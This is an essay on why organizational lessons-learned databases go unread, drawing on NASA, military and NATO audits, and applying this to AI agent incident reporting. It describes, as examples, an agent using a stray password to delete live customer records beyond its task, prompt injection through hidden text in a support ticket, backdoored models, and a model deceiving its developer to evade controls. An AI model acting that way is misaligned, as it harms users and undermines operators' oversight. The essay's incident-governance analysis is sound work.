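# Why lessons-learned databases often fail, and what that means for AI agent incidents

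## What a lessons-learned database is and what counts as an agent incident

A lessons-learned database is an organization's searchable store of lessons from past work, kept for people who were not there. A lesson is a statement of what to do differently, based on something that happened, and of the conditions under which it applies. *Intelligent lessons learned systems* (Weber, 2001) reports that companies, governments and armed forces have run such databases since the late 1980s. Audits have repeatedly found that few people read them, add to them or act on them. This problem now matters for AI agents too, because companies are using them, some do damage or act outside their limits, and several groups have begun building databases of what went wrong.

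A lessons-learned database is meant to stand in for first-hand experience. NASA, the US space agency, tripled its number of projects in the 1990s while its staff shrank, so relatively inexperienced managers led many of them. Earlier managers had usually spent years on other missions first. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, published *NASA* (2002), the agency's database held more than 900 lessons, and NASA's rules required managers to consult it before major milestones and add to it throughout their projects. By NASA's definition, a lesson must be significant (it has a real or assumed effect on operations), valid (it is factually correct) and applicable (it identifies a specific design, process or decision that makes a failure less likely or a success easier to repeat).

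Armed forces also keep many lessons-learned databases. *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems* (Weber, Aha and colleagues, 2000) reports that more than a dozen US military collections were easy to find on the open internet and that many more were on classified networks. Among civilian industries, construction stands out, at least in research. *Two decades of design research on lessons-learned systems* (Hou and El-Gayar, 2024) reviewed published designs for such systems. Of the eleven that met its criteria, five were for architecture, engineering and construction, and three were for product design.

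Weber and colleagues give an example of an entry, about evacuating civilians from a country in crisis. Its context field describes a civilian airport that quickly becomes a busy military one. The lesson is that military flights overload the local air traffic controllers, and the recommended action is to bring military controllers with the evacuation force. The US joint forces' database of the time held 908 lessons, each with 43 fields, most of them for filing and retrieval.

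### Observed and learned

The phrase "lessons learned" blurs the difference between a lesson observed, which someone has written down, and a lesson learned, which has changed behavior or a system. In its handbook for lessons-learned staff, NATO (2022) states that nobody has learned a lesson "until something changes in the way we operate".

The alliance's procedure builds this into its labels. An officer who sees an exercise turn out better or worse than expected submits an observation. Staff then look for the root cause, propose a remedy and name the authority that could order it, and the entry becomes a "lesson identified". If the authority only "notes" the remedy, the process ends and the entry goes to an archive that users cannot open without help from the portal's managers. If the authority approves the remedy, it assigns someone to carry it out. The entry becomes a "lesson learned" only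 after the remedy has been carried out and, where necessary, someone has confirmed that it worked.

The gap between lessons identified and lessons learned can be very wide. NATO's *IBAN Follow Up Performance Audit Report on the Lessons Learned Process* (2025), which the alliance's own auditors completed in 2023, reports that the portal listed three of the 142 lessons identified in major exercises in 2013 and 2014 as learned. The count rose to 85 out of 152 for selected exercises in 2019 and 2020, but in December 2021 the portal also held 1,309 observations that had not moved for more than a year. These are counts of labels, so if a unit fixed a problem but never updated the entry, it would be counted as a failure. A lesson could also be labelled learned without improving anything, and the auditors concluded that the alliance had no way to assess fully whether its lessons were making exercises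 better.

### The chain a lesson has to pass

Between an event and a change in what people do, a lesson has to get through seven steps.

1. Someone notices that something went wrong, or nearly did.
2. That person reports it. Blame and liability discourage this, and some schemes answer with a safe harbor: a legal promise not to use a good-faith report, or not to use it fully, against the reporter.
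3. Someone records the lesson with its context. Decontextualization is the loss of the circumstances that made the lesson true or useful.
4. Someone checks it: was the stated cause really the cause, and would the remedy have helped?
5. A person who needs the lesson finds it. Retrieval neglect is the failure to consult stored lessons at the moment they would matter.
6. The lesson still holds. An entry is stale if the system, the people or the surroundings have changed so much that it no longer does.
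7. The person applies it.

Official descriptions tend to be shorter. GAO lists collection, verification, storage and dissemination, and Hou and El-Gayar add reuse. Neither list includes the noticing step or any check on whether an old lesson still holds.

In step five, either a user searches for a lesson or the system sends it to them. Searching requires a user who has time, knows where to look, can work the search tool and can interpret the result. Weber and colleagues thought it generally unrealistic to expect all four. They proposed active delivery, in which the system presents a lesson to a person when they are making the decision it concerns. In their design, a planner who chose a commercial airfield as a staging base would immediately get the advice about military controllers.

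Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that people report half of all events worth learning from, that 80% of the reports yield a sound lesson, that someone who needs the lesson finds it 30% of the time, and that half of those people apply it. (Four figures cover the seven steps here. Noticing is part of the first, recording and checking make up the second, and staying valid is part of the last.) The share of events that change anything is then

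0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06

or 6%. Out of 1,000 events, 500 lead to a report, 400 to a sound lesson, 120 to a lesson that somebody finds in time, and 60 to a change. Only one of the four rates is below one half, and 94% of events still change nothing.

The same arithmetic shows roughly which improvements would help most. Perfect checking would raise the 6% only to 7.5%, while perfect reporting or perfect application would each raise it to 12%. If everyone who needed a lesson found it, the figure would be 20%. An organization with these numbers would therefore do better to spend its budget on helping people find lessons than on writing better entries.

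In practice, though, the rates affect one another. Officials told NATO's auditors that exercises can produce so many duplicate, irrelevant or poor observations that headquarters filter them in spreadsheets and other tools before anything goes into the portal. A drive for more reports could easily lower the share that yields a sound lesson and make searching harder.

A failure that recurs has more chances to prompt a change. If each occurrence independently has a 6% chance of doing so, a failure that happens twenty times has about a 71% chance of producing at least one change. That may be tolerable for a small, frequent fault, but it is no comfort when the failure is rare and very damaging.

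### Agents, incidents and near misses

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take actions over many steps toward a goal. The developer is the organization that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that puts the agent into use; one company can be both. The agent log records the agent's instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results.

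An agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm or broke the limits its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. These are broad working definitions, and official definitions differ.

The source closest to the subject is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA handles signals intelligence, and CISA works on the security of civilian networks and infrastructure. They write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. Their "SI agents" are generative models with software that gives them tools. Townsend (2026) calls them AI agents in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

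The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed. Those measures can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. The definition does not require harm, and it applies whether the agent was in development, under evaluation or in use, and whether or not anyone outside was affected. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

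The definition depends mainly on the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. If an agent tidying up a company's test database finds a password for the live database and uses it to delete customer records, that is a control incident. If the password turns out to have expired, it is probably a near-miss. If the agent instead deletes the records because hidden text in a customer's support ticket told it to, that is prompt injection, in which hostile text redirects an agent that reads it. The agencies treat this deletion as instructed, because the attacker instructed it, so they do not count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a deliberately backdoored model, which someone has trained to misbehave on a secret signal, the same way.

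NIST, NSA and CISA's comparison of the new category with ordinary cybersecurity incidents helps explain why the line is drawn there. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without authorization. But an unauthorized payment, or an unauthorized message to an outsider, may be a control incident without any break-in. An agent under prompt injection is first of all the target of an attack, and security teams already have procedures for attacks.

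The distinction is useful for learning lessons because the remedies differ. Hostile text calls for better handling of untrusted input, while an agent that uses a stray password without permission calls for tighter permissions and perhaps different training. But the distinction is awkward to apply, because the deployer sees the same missing records in both cases and may need the full agent log to work out which kind of event it was. The operators of a database that took only control incidents would have to determine the cause before accepting an entry.

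Other definitions are wider. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them and finds that they differ mainly in whether they require actual harm or also include harm that might have happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection covering AI of every kind, uses the broader kind of definition. So does the Agent Incident Registry, run by the security company Enkrypt AI. The registry lists demonstrations by researchers but marks them separately from cases of real harm.

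| Definition | What makes an event count | Does it cover events without harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, control incident | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls | Yes, with near-misses as a separate category |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system | Yes |
| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event with an agent as actor, target or consequential source | Yes |
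| OECD, AI incident | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Death, or serious harm of similar kinds | No |
| California's SB 53, critical safety incident | One of four listed events, such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | In one case: a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so raises catastrophic risk |

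Some of these definitions include prompt injection. The Agent Incident Registry counts agents as targets, so a hijacked agent qualifies. Its separate "safety failure" class is for cases where no adversary supplied the trigger, and is its closest equivalent to the agencies' control incident. Usage varies even within NIST. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), describes a report on incidents that covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

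So counts of "AI incidents" from different sources can't be compared. If an expired password stopped an agent from wiping customer records, the event would merit an entry in the AI Incident Database but would not meet the EU's definition, although the lesson about stray passwords is the same as if the records had been wiped. Sidhu and colleagues raise another problem, which is especially serious for agents. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm spread over many separate deployments of one model.

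### Where agent lessons are kept

Lessons about agents currently sit in five kinds of places.

- Public incident databases collect reported harms from AI in general; the numbering of the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697 by September 2026, with recent entries on police misuse of license-plate readers and on an AI scribe that put false drug use into a patient's record.
- Agent registries, such as the Agent Incident Registry, take only events that involve agents and give each one a permanent number, subject to rules about sources.
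- Developers' reports describe what a company's own models did in testing or in use, in whatever detail the company chooses or the law requires.
- Internal post-mortems are the reviews that a developer or deployer writes for its own staff after a failure.
- Instruction files are text files of standing advice that an agent reads before or during its work, which makes them the only store on this list with the agent as its intended reader.

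## Why stored lessons go unread

The best-documented case of an unread lessons database is NASA's Lessons Learned Information System. Between 2001 and 2012, congressional auditors at GAO, NASA's inspector general, and the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia each found that few of the system's intended readers used it regularly.

### What NASA's managers told the auditors

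In late 1999 NASA lost two Mars probes within ten weeks, and the second loss, of Mars Polar Lander, repeated an old mistake. The failure of the earlier Mars Observer mission had taught engineers that a spacecraft should keep sending data about its own condition during critical moments. As GAO recounts, NASA nevertheless designed the Lander without the means to do so during its descent. When the craft went silent, a review board had to infer that false signals from its unfolding legs had probably shut off the engines too early. The missing data would not have saved the Lander, which cost $113 million to develop, but NASA would have known much more about why it crashed. (The designers may have known the lesson and overruled it to save money or time, in which case no database would have helped.)

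Members of Congress asked GAO whether NASA was applying its past lessons. GAO sent an online questionnaire to all 192 of NASA's program and project managers and received 115 usable replies, a response rate of 60% (*Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process*, 2001).

Until the survey, 27% of the managers had not known that the system existed. Only 17.5%, about 20 people, had applied a lesson from it. Over the previous two years, 45% reported at least one search and 22% reported none, while most of the others did not know. Lack of awareness explains only part of the neglect, since most of the managers who knew about the system had not used anything from it. 58% said that NASA's systems seldom let them retrieve the right lesson at the right time. The managers mostly picked up lessons in engineering reviews, in project briefings and from colleagues.

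These figures could be skewed because some managers did not reply. If those managers ignored the questionnaire for the same reasons they ignored the database, actual use was even lower.

GAO's full report, in January 2002, shows how much work a thorough search took. One official told GAO that reviewing the database had taken about two weeks. One project went through every entry and attached the relevant ones to its plan for mission assurance (the work of checking that a spacecraft will be safe and reliable). Another sorted all the entries into a matrix by technical field, and teams of specialists then checked which ones applied. The office in charge counted visits and searches but not the lessons people applied, so NASA could not tell whether any of this work was useful.

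NASA broadly agreed with GAO's recommendations, and GAO's tracking page lists all ten as "Closed – Implemented". Some of these closures look generous. One recommendation was to measure whether the lessons effort was working, and GAO closed it while NASA was still developing the measures. Another was to send key lessons to users. NASA set up an e-mail subscription for new lessons in a user's areas of interest, but it sends each lesson when it is filed, which is rarely when the user needs it.

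The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes NASA's lessons-learned system as much simpler to use than the shuttle program's other databases. Even so, the board found that engineers used it "only on an ad hoc basis" and that senior safety managers did not use it when making decisions. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Managers had known for years that foam was hitting shuttles, but they had come to see it as a maintenance matter. Because they had the information and misjudged it, a better search engine would not have fixed the problem, and it would be a stretch to blame the accident on how little the lessons system was used.

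The next full audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), came nine years later. Auditors surveyed all 32 flight projects that NASA had launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and 28 managers answered. Sixteen had used the system and twelve had contributed to it. Only six of the sixteen users called it useful. One manager said the team had found nothing of use, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box".

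| | GAO, 2001 | NASA Office of Inspector General, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answered | 115 of 192 program and project managers | 28 managers, from 32 flight projects |
| Use | 17.5% had applied a lesson from the system | 57% had used it; 21% called it useful |
| Contributions | 23% had submitted a lesson in the past two years | 43% had contributed lessons from their project |

The two columns do not show a trend. Applying a lesson is a stricter test than using the system, and the 2012 survey left out managers whose projects had not flown. Also, 11 of the 28 managers in that survey worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which has its own lessons process.

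The Jet Propulsion Laboratory was also the only NASA center that contributed steadily. It added 71 lessons from 2005 through 2010, about twelve a year, while the Glenn and Johnson centers averaged one a year each. Kennedy Space Center's total was 85, but 80 of those arrived in 2010, nearly all about the shuttle program, which was about to end. Funding does not explain the differences. In fiscal years 2008 to 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 from headquarters for lessons work and contributed 35 lessons, or $2,000 each. Glenn received about $470,000 and contributed five, or $94,000 each. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the laboratory added its own funds and Glenn's money also paid for agency-wide work, but those factors are unlikely to account for all of it.

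In 2007, NASA loosened its rules. Instead of asking for lessons throughout a project, it began asking for them only when the project closed. By that point, the early decisions were often years old and a different manager was in charge. Only 10 of the 28 managers knew they had any duty to contribute.

The managers' explanations are mostly sensible. Several told the NASA Office of Inspector General that their spacecraft were one of a kind, or that the stored lessons came from projects nothing like theirs. Another team had passed its lessons directly to the next satellite project in the same series and saw no use for them elsewhere. One manager said that there was no budget for writing lessons, that projects were nearly always short of money and time already, and that NASA broke up the teams soon after launch.

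The system cost $782,000 in fiscal year 2011, and the inspector general doubted that it was worth the money. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for the system, thought it was, citing monthly usage figures. Neither had enough evidence to show who was right, because the audits measured use and opinion, and nobody had measured how many failures the system prevented. A database that six of 28 managers find useful could still be worth its cost. At the 2011 rate of spending, and ignoring inflation, the development cost of Mars Polar Lander would have paid for the system for 144 years. If the database saved one such spacecraft in a century, it would save more money than it cost, and a survey of 28 managers would very probably not detect that benefit.

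### The same trouble in the armed forces

NASA could be a special case, since it often builds things nobody has built before. Armed forces run similar exercises year after year, which should suit a lessons database much better. GAO's *Military Training* (1995) reviewed the lessons programs of the four US services and the Joint Staff, which works across them.

Military staff made similarly little use of their lessons databases. One Air Force command held more than 4,000 lessons and in 1994 received about one request a week from its units. Some units had never heard of the database, and those that had could order lessons only by mail. The Marine Corps sent its lessons on CD-ROM to more than 500 organizations, but a Marine who had spent over a year at one headquarters knew of nobody who had used them. Navy staff said they were too busy to search through some 4,000 unranked reports and got their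 lessons from newsletters, messages and colleagues on other ships.

The Air Force's report on the relief operation in Somalia stated that almost every problem there was already in the joint lessons database. For example, the service had sent out an airlift communications system without qualified operators, as it had during the Gulf War two years earlier. Joint Staff officials told GAO that poor training on a transport planning system had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s. Failure to consult past lessons doesn't explain all of this. Somebody may well have read the entry about missing operators but lacked the people or the authority to act on it.

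To keep its database tidy, Navy staff screened out any lesson that resembled one already on file. This made things worse, because a fault that had turned up twenty times looked the same as one that had turned up once.

The Army did better, at least on one problem. Its lessons center had about 25 analysts, while the other services' programs had a handful of people each, and it looked for patterns across reports instead of waiting for units to search them. The center studied friendly-fire incidents at the Army's main training center from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them. According to GAO, these incidents fell by more than half. This is one of the few measures of outcomes, rather than user numbers, in this literature, but it is a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes in training over those years could account for some of the drop.

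GAO later closed all its recommendations from this audit as implemented, as it did with NASA's. One recommendation from this audit was that the services and the Joint Staff analyze their lessons for trends. GAO closed it even though the same entry on its tracking page records that the Joint Staff lacked the resources to do the analysis.

Complaints that military lessons go unused are older than the databases and have outlasted several of them. A history from NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University, quotes a 1979 GAO audit which found that the military's systems for putting exercise lessons to use "were not effective". In March 2015, GAO's *Operational Contract Support* examined how the joint lessons system handled one subject, the use of contractors to support operations. It found that military organizations were generally not sharing such lessons there, partly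 because the system had no label for the subject and no set place to put them. Users had no good way to search for these lessons, on which billions of dollars depended. The Joint Staff set up a shared area for them later that year, and then a standard format for titles.

### When skipping the search makes sense

It is tempting to put all this down to laziness or a bad culture, and GAO's reports on NASA do lean on culture. But a manager who never opens the database may be making a reasonable choice. A search is worth the trouble only if

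chance of finding a relevant lesson × value of that lesson > cost of the search.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 2% chance that a search will turn up something new and relevant, and that such a lesson would save ten hours of work. The search is then worth 0.02 × 10 hours, or 12 minutes. If it takes 20 minutes, the manager should skip it. For a 20-minute search to break even, the chance of success would have to be about 3.3%. (These figures are for illustration; nobody has measured them at NASA.)

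GAO's respondents said they knew the lessons of their own programs well and those of other centers much less well. A search doesn't help a team if it returns only what they already know, but a lesson from another center may come from a very different kind of project, as several managers in the 2012 audit complained.

Experience then makes the problem worse. If each search has a 2% chance of success, a manager who searches ten times has an 82% chance of finding nothing (0.98 to the tenth power). Managers who find nothing would conclude that the system is useless and tell their colleagues so, even though it was performing as assumed. One of GAO's respondents complained of having to "weed through all the irrelevant lessons" to reach the few valuable ones.

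A search can also be worth more to the agency than to the manager who does it. Suppose one search in 10,000 would prevent the loss of a spacecraft like Mars Polar Lander. The average search would then be worth $11,300 to NASA, far more than 20 minutes of anyone's time. But 9,999 out of 10,000 managers would see no benefit from those 20 minutes, which would come out of their own schedules and budgets. When failures are rare and very expensive, each manager can have good reason to skip the search, even though the organization ends up worse off when they all do.

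NASA tried making searches compulsory, but a rule does not make them shorter or improve the results. A busy team therefore does the minimum needed to comply, as the team that checked its box did. Changing one of the terms in the inequality, such as the search time or the chance of success, would help. A search that takes five minutes instead of 20 is worthwhile at the original 2% chance of success. So is a 20-minute search with a 4% chance, because its expected saving is 24 minutes.

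AI models have probably already reduced the time needed to find relevant lessons. A current model could compare the 900 entries NASA had in 2002 with a project plan and return a short list in minutes, a task that once took people two weeks. Somebody would still have to judge the list, and the model could miss an entry or misapply one. But an organization that still expects its staff to search by keyword is giving them work that it could mostly eliminate.

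### Bringing the lesson to the decision

Active delivery removes the search. If a relevant lesson appears on screen at the moment of decision and takes 30 seconds to read, then with the same ten hours at stake, reading such lessons is worthwhile even if only one in 1,200 helps.

Weber, Aha and colleagues tested their military planning tool on simulated evacuations of civilians. Plans that used the tool's lessons took less time and led to fewer casualties among evacuees and friendly troops than plans that did not. This is decent evidence that a good lesson helps if it arrives on time and the planner follows it. A simulation cannot show whether a tired officer would follow the advice or dismiss it. The method also requires someone to write out each lesson's conditions in a form that software can compare with a half-finished plan.

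NASA considered something similar in 2002, when a team of 38 employees drafted a plan to redesign the lessons system so that key information would reach project staff as they made critical decisions. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency never finalized the plan, but GAO's tracking page lists it as issued and gives that as grounds for closing a recommendation. NASA went ahead with the e-mail subscription but never began delivering lessons at the time of decisions, so the poor results of 2012 are not evidence against that approach.

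Other organizations that GAO visited in 2001 did push lessons out. The Department of Energy sent automatic e-mail alerts about important ones. At Ford, new practices appeared whenever someone opened the database, and each plant had a person, usually a production engineer, whose job included receiving them. Ford's experts also checked the entries, and every plant had to raise productivity by 5% a year, so managers were looking for ideas that would help. In terms of the inequality, Ford had raised the value of a hit. However, GAO chose these organizations for their reputation and did not test whether pushing lessons made them successful.

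Active delivery has a weakness, which is that it demands people's attention. The one-in-1,200 figure holds only if people keep reading, and nobody will read 1,199 useless warnings with an open mind. One NASA manager told GAO, "Too much data inhibits information." A delivery system therefore has to hold back most of what it could show, and much of the work is deciding what to hold back. That decision depends on whether each entry is still true and how well it states the conditions under which it applies, many of which are left out when the entry is written.

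### Stories and mentors

When GAO asked NASA's managers how to improve the sharing of lessons, their first choice was mentoring, and several suggested storytelling. This partly reflected familiarity, since they already learned most of their lessons from other people. But an experienced engineer can also tell, in one conversation, which of a hundred lessons applies to the problem at hand. The listener can ask questions too, which restores some of the context that a written entry loses.

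NASA did some of this. Its training academy published stories by senior managers, each one to three pages long, on subjects such as when to say no to a project's demands. Its annual project management seminar drew about a fifth of NASA's managers, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, but in February 2012 the agency announced that it would discontinue the seminar. One manager had put nothing into the database because it was "just not an effective tool", but had shared lessons at the seminar and at similar events.

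But conversation reaches only the people an expert happens to know, and it stops when the expert retires, which was NASA's original worry. Marine Corps units passed on lessons from flying the F-35 fighter to the other services by phoning colleagues, HSToday reported from another GAO audit. An Air Force pilot whose unit had no such contact would have missed them. In 1995, military officials told GAO that leaders heard about the worst problems informally, at conferences and planning meetings. GAO replied that the informal route could not be working well, because the same problems kept recurring.

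Managers preferred mentoring and storytelling, and that preference has some value as evidence because people do use channels they like. But no audit here measured whether either method prevented anything.

### Lessons that nobody has to look up

The surest way for an organization to deal with unread lessons is to build them into design standards, software, training courses or legal rules, so that people follow each lesson whether or not they know what prompted it.

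Aviation uses airworthiness directives to match safety lessons to the aircraft they affect. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or other part and expects the same condition in others of that design. The directive lists the affected models, describes the danger, and sets out what owners must do and by when, such as inspecting a part, replacing it, or observing a new operating limit. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without complying, though an owner can ask the agency to approve an equally safe alternative. Because each directive lists the models it covers, a mechanic doesn't have to search hundreds of lessons and guess which ones apply.

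This is expensive, so it suits only a small share of lessons. Somebody has to establish the cause, find a remedy that fits every aircraft on the list and make all their owners pay for it. A binding lesson can also be inadequate, and then everyone follows it. Within days of a Boeing 737 MAX crash off Indonesia in October 2018, the agency ordered operators to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but this did not fix the aircraft. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March after the same automatic system again pushed the nose down, and regulators then grounded the fleet.

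NASA's rules called for lessons to be added to each center's documents and training, but the NASA Office of Inspector General found that six of the ten centers did not link lessons to their engineering standards. This may have mattered more than how often people searched the database, because engineers have to read the standards anyway and would see the lessons there without searching for them.

Military lessons can also change practice without many people reading the database. The Army's success in dealing with friendly fire came from an action plan, not from more database visits. In 2010 GAO reported that trainers at Army and Marine Corps sites had used lessons to make significant changes to the combat training of support troops. In such a case, a count of database users would include the handful of trainers who read the lessons but miss the thousands of soldiers who train differently because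 of them and have never heard of the database.

In 2001, a NASA manager responding to GAO wrote that the real improvement comes from "actually engineering the lessons into the processes", which is "costly and hard".

### Do the builders of agents look anything up?

Nobody appears to have asked the people who build or deploy AI agents GAO's questions: whether they know of the public incident databases, how often they search them, and whether they have ever changed a design because of an entry. The databases are growing, but their size does not show whether these people use them. Page views would not show this either, since journalists, researchers and lawyers also read about AI failures, and NASA's experience shows that a count of visits reveals little.

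Most current proposals also concern the supply of reports. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University talk at a NIST workshop in May, suggests a compulsory repository under federal oversight, an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and a register of AI systems created before any incident occurs. The first two might bring in more and better reports, but judging by the experience of NASA and the Air Force, they would not by themselves get people to read them.

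The register is more promising for reuse. Some governments already keep public registers that record an AI system's purpose, inputs, outputs and techniques, and who is responsible for it. Turri proposes linking these records to incident reports, mainly to trace a system's history and watch for risks. The same link could also be used to send reports to deployers. A deployer who registered an agent that reads customer e-mail and issues refunds could receive reports of incidents involving similar agents, even without knowing that the database existed. However, registers that give only high-level details would produce rough matches, and an agent's tools and permissions can change long after registration.

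Deploying an agent involves a few decisions that a person usually has to make in software, and each of these is a better time to show them a lesson.

The best time to show someone a stored lesson is probably when they are granting a permission. Suppose an engineer is about to give an agent a password for a live customer database. The software has a record of which agent it is, which database it will use and whether the access includes deletion, so it can show a lesson that closely fits the case. The lesson might say that agents have used broad credentials to go beyond their task, and recommend a read-only account. The engineer reads two lines and changes one setting. If the lesson is sound enough, the company can make the read-only account the default and require a reason for broader access, which makes the lesson closer to a directive than to advice.

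Connecting a tool raises different risks. A mailbox or a queue of support tickets exposes the agent to prompt injection, and the person who connects it may be thinking only about convenience. A useful lesson here would be that an agent with access to outsiders' messages should not also be able to send money without approval. Neither permission looks alarming on its own, so the software would have to check the new tool against everything the agent can already do.

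Launch is the last chance to look at the whole system. It also has the most support from the NASA evidence, since managers there named engineering reviews as their main source of lessons. A reviewer could bring the five or six most relevant incidents to the meeting and ask the team what would keep each from happening again. But by launch the team has made most of its choices and wants to ship, so it will resist a lesson that calls for a redesign more than it would have a month earlier.

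All of this assumes that a person makes the decision, but agents themselves choose tools and actions many times an hour. To affect those choices, a lesson would have to be in the agent's context.

Showing lessons to engineers when they set an agent's permissions would also let deployers collect the evidence that NASA never had. The software could record whether the engineer narrowed the access after seeing a lesson. A large deployer could show lessons for a random half of requests, then compare how many permissions engineers cut back in each half and, over a longer period, how many agents went beyond their limits. Serious incidents may be too rare for such a trial to detect a difference within a year, but near misses and blocked actions are more common, and the deployer could count both from its logs.

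## What a lesson loses when it is written down

Showing an engineer a lesson at the right moment helps only if the lesson makes sense to someone who wasn't involved in the event it came from. Dozens of circumstances may have mattered in that event, and the several people who handle the lesson before a stranger reads it usually leave out most of them.

### How the circumstances drop out

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer uses an agent to issue refunds through an outside payment service. One afternoon the service pays each refund but takes so long to confirm it that the agent treats the request as failed and tries again. Some customers get the same refund five times. Many payment services prevent this by letting the caller attach a reference number to each request and ignoring any request that repeats a number. The retailer's service is old and lacks this feature, and everyone on the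 team knows it.

The engineer who documents the failure writes, "The agent repeated refunds after timeouts. We switched off automatic retries." The engineer doesn't mention the missing reference numbers, because they are obvious to everyone in the room.

The editor of the company's lessons database wants the entry to help more than one team, so the editor changes it to "Agents should not automatically retry actions that time out." A lawyer then removes the amount lost and the name of the payment service, which was the last clue a reader could have used to work out what was unusual about the case.

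The company passes the entry to an industry database, where two people read it. One runs an agent that books hospital appointments through a system that does ignore repeated requests. This reader switches off retries, and every brief network fault then leaves some patients without an appointment. The other reader finds it obvious that retries need care and closes the page. The entry should have told both of them to check that the receiving system ignores repeated requests before letting an agent retry a payment or a booking.

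The engineer kept the entry brief, the editor made it more general, and the lawyer protected a supplier. All three did competent work, but none of them could see what the others had taken out.

Misapplied lessons can do more harm than the lesson does good. Suppose that a lesson saves ten hours where its conditions hold and costs five hours where they do not, and that the conditions hold for 30% of the people who follow it. The average effect is

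0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 hours.

Suppose a true lesson saves 10 hours for each of the 30% of readers whose situation it fits, and loses 5 hours for each of the others who apply it. If everyone applies it, the average effect is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 hours, so people would be better off without it. If the entry states the conditions under which the lesson applies, and four-fifths of the readers it does not fit leave it alone, only 14% of all readers misapply it. The average effect is then 0.3 × 10 − 0.14 × 5 = 2.3 hours saved.

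### Writing for strangers

How much a writer has to spell out depends on the reader. Markus (2001), in *Toward a Theory of Knowledge Reuse*, distinguished four kinds of people who reuse recorded knowledge:

- Shared work producers made the record themselves and come back to it later.
- Shared work practitioners do similar work somewhere else.
- Expertise-seeking novices have a problem outside their own field and want an expert's answer.
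- Secondary knowledge miners go through other people's records to answer a question the writers never had in mind.

The refund note was good enough for the team that wrote it, but one short entry can't serve every reader. An engineer with a refund agent at another shop would also need to know how the payment service handled repeats. The manager of a small clinic, who may not know what a timeout is, would need step-by-step instructions for a check. A researcher counting how often agents repeat payments would want the dates and sums that the lawyer removed.

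Markus concluded that records often need a lot of rework before new kinds of reader can use them, and that the people who wrote them rarely have the time or incentive to do it. Markus proposed better incentives and the use of intermediaries to prepare the material for others. But the editor in the refund story was an intermediary and made things worse. An intermediary probably has to go back to the engineer and ask when the advice would be bad.

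Sometimes the engineer recording a lesson won't know what caused the failure. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) surveyed people involved in 122 transfers of best practice inside eight companies. The main barriers were that recipients lacked the background knowledge to use the practice, the two units had a difficult relationship, or nobody was sure why the practice worked. These mattered more than the motivational problems managers commonly blamed, such as one unit hoarding its methods or another refusing to learn from outsiders. The survey covered successful practices, so its results apply only roughly to failures. But uncertainty about causes is probably at least as bad after a failure, which may have happened only once.

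In *Getting It Right the Second Time*, Szulanski and Winter (2002) conclude that because people overestimate how well they understand a practice, they should first copy a working example as closely as possible and adapt it only once they get the same results. Close copying is hard with a factory but fairly easy with software. A deployer that has repaired an agent can store the new permission settings with the lesson, and another team can copy them exactly, including details nobody realized were important.

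### When stored documents cost a bid

Most research on lessons databases examines whether people use them, but Haas and Hansen (2005), in *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance*, asked whether using them helps. They studied 182 sales teams at a management consulting company, each bidding for a client's business. The teams could use documents from the company's electronic databases and get advice from colleagues outside the team. Haas and Hansen compared how much each team used these sources with whether it won the bid, and checked whether the relationship depended on the team's experience and on how much it needed to stand out from competitors.

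Whether using the company's documents and advice helped a team win its bid depended on the team's experience and its need to stand out. Highly experienced teams that used them were more likely to lose their bids than inexperienced teams that did. Teams with a strong need to stand out were less likely to win if they used the documents. In other situations, using the company's knowledge improved a team's chances.

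A plausible reason is that experienced teams had little to learn and spent scarce time searching. Documents written for earlier clients may also have led teams to repeat what the company had offered before, which hurts a bid when the client wants something new. A second paper by Haas and Hansen (2007), *Different Knowledge, Different Benefits*, found that documents saved teams time but did not improve the quality of their work, while personal advice improved quality but saved no time. This fits NASA managers' preference for learning from colleagues, who can adjust what they know to the case at hand.

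The 2005 study covers one company, and its documents were sales aids rather than lessons from failures. Haas and Hansen did not assign documents to teams at random, so teams may have searched more when a bid was already going badly, which would make the documents look more harmful than they were. Standing out is also seldom a goal in safety work, which often requires everyone to do the same thing. The study is decent evidence that stored knowledge can hurt when it doesn't fit the task, but it gives no estimate of how often safety lessons do harm.

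### What an agent leaves behind

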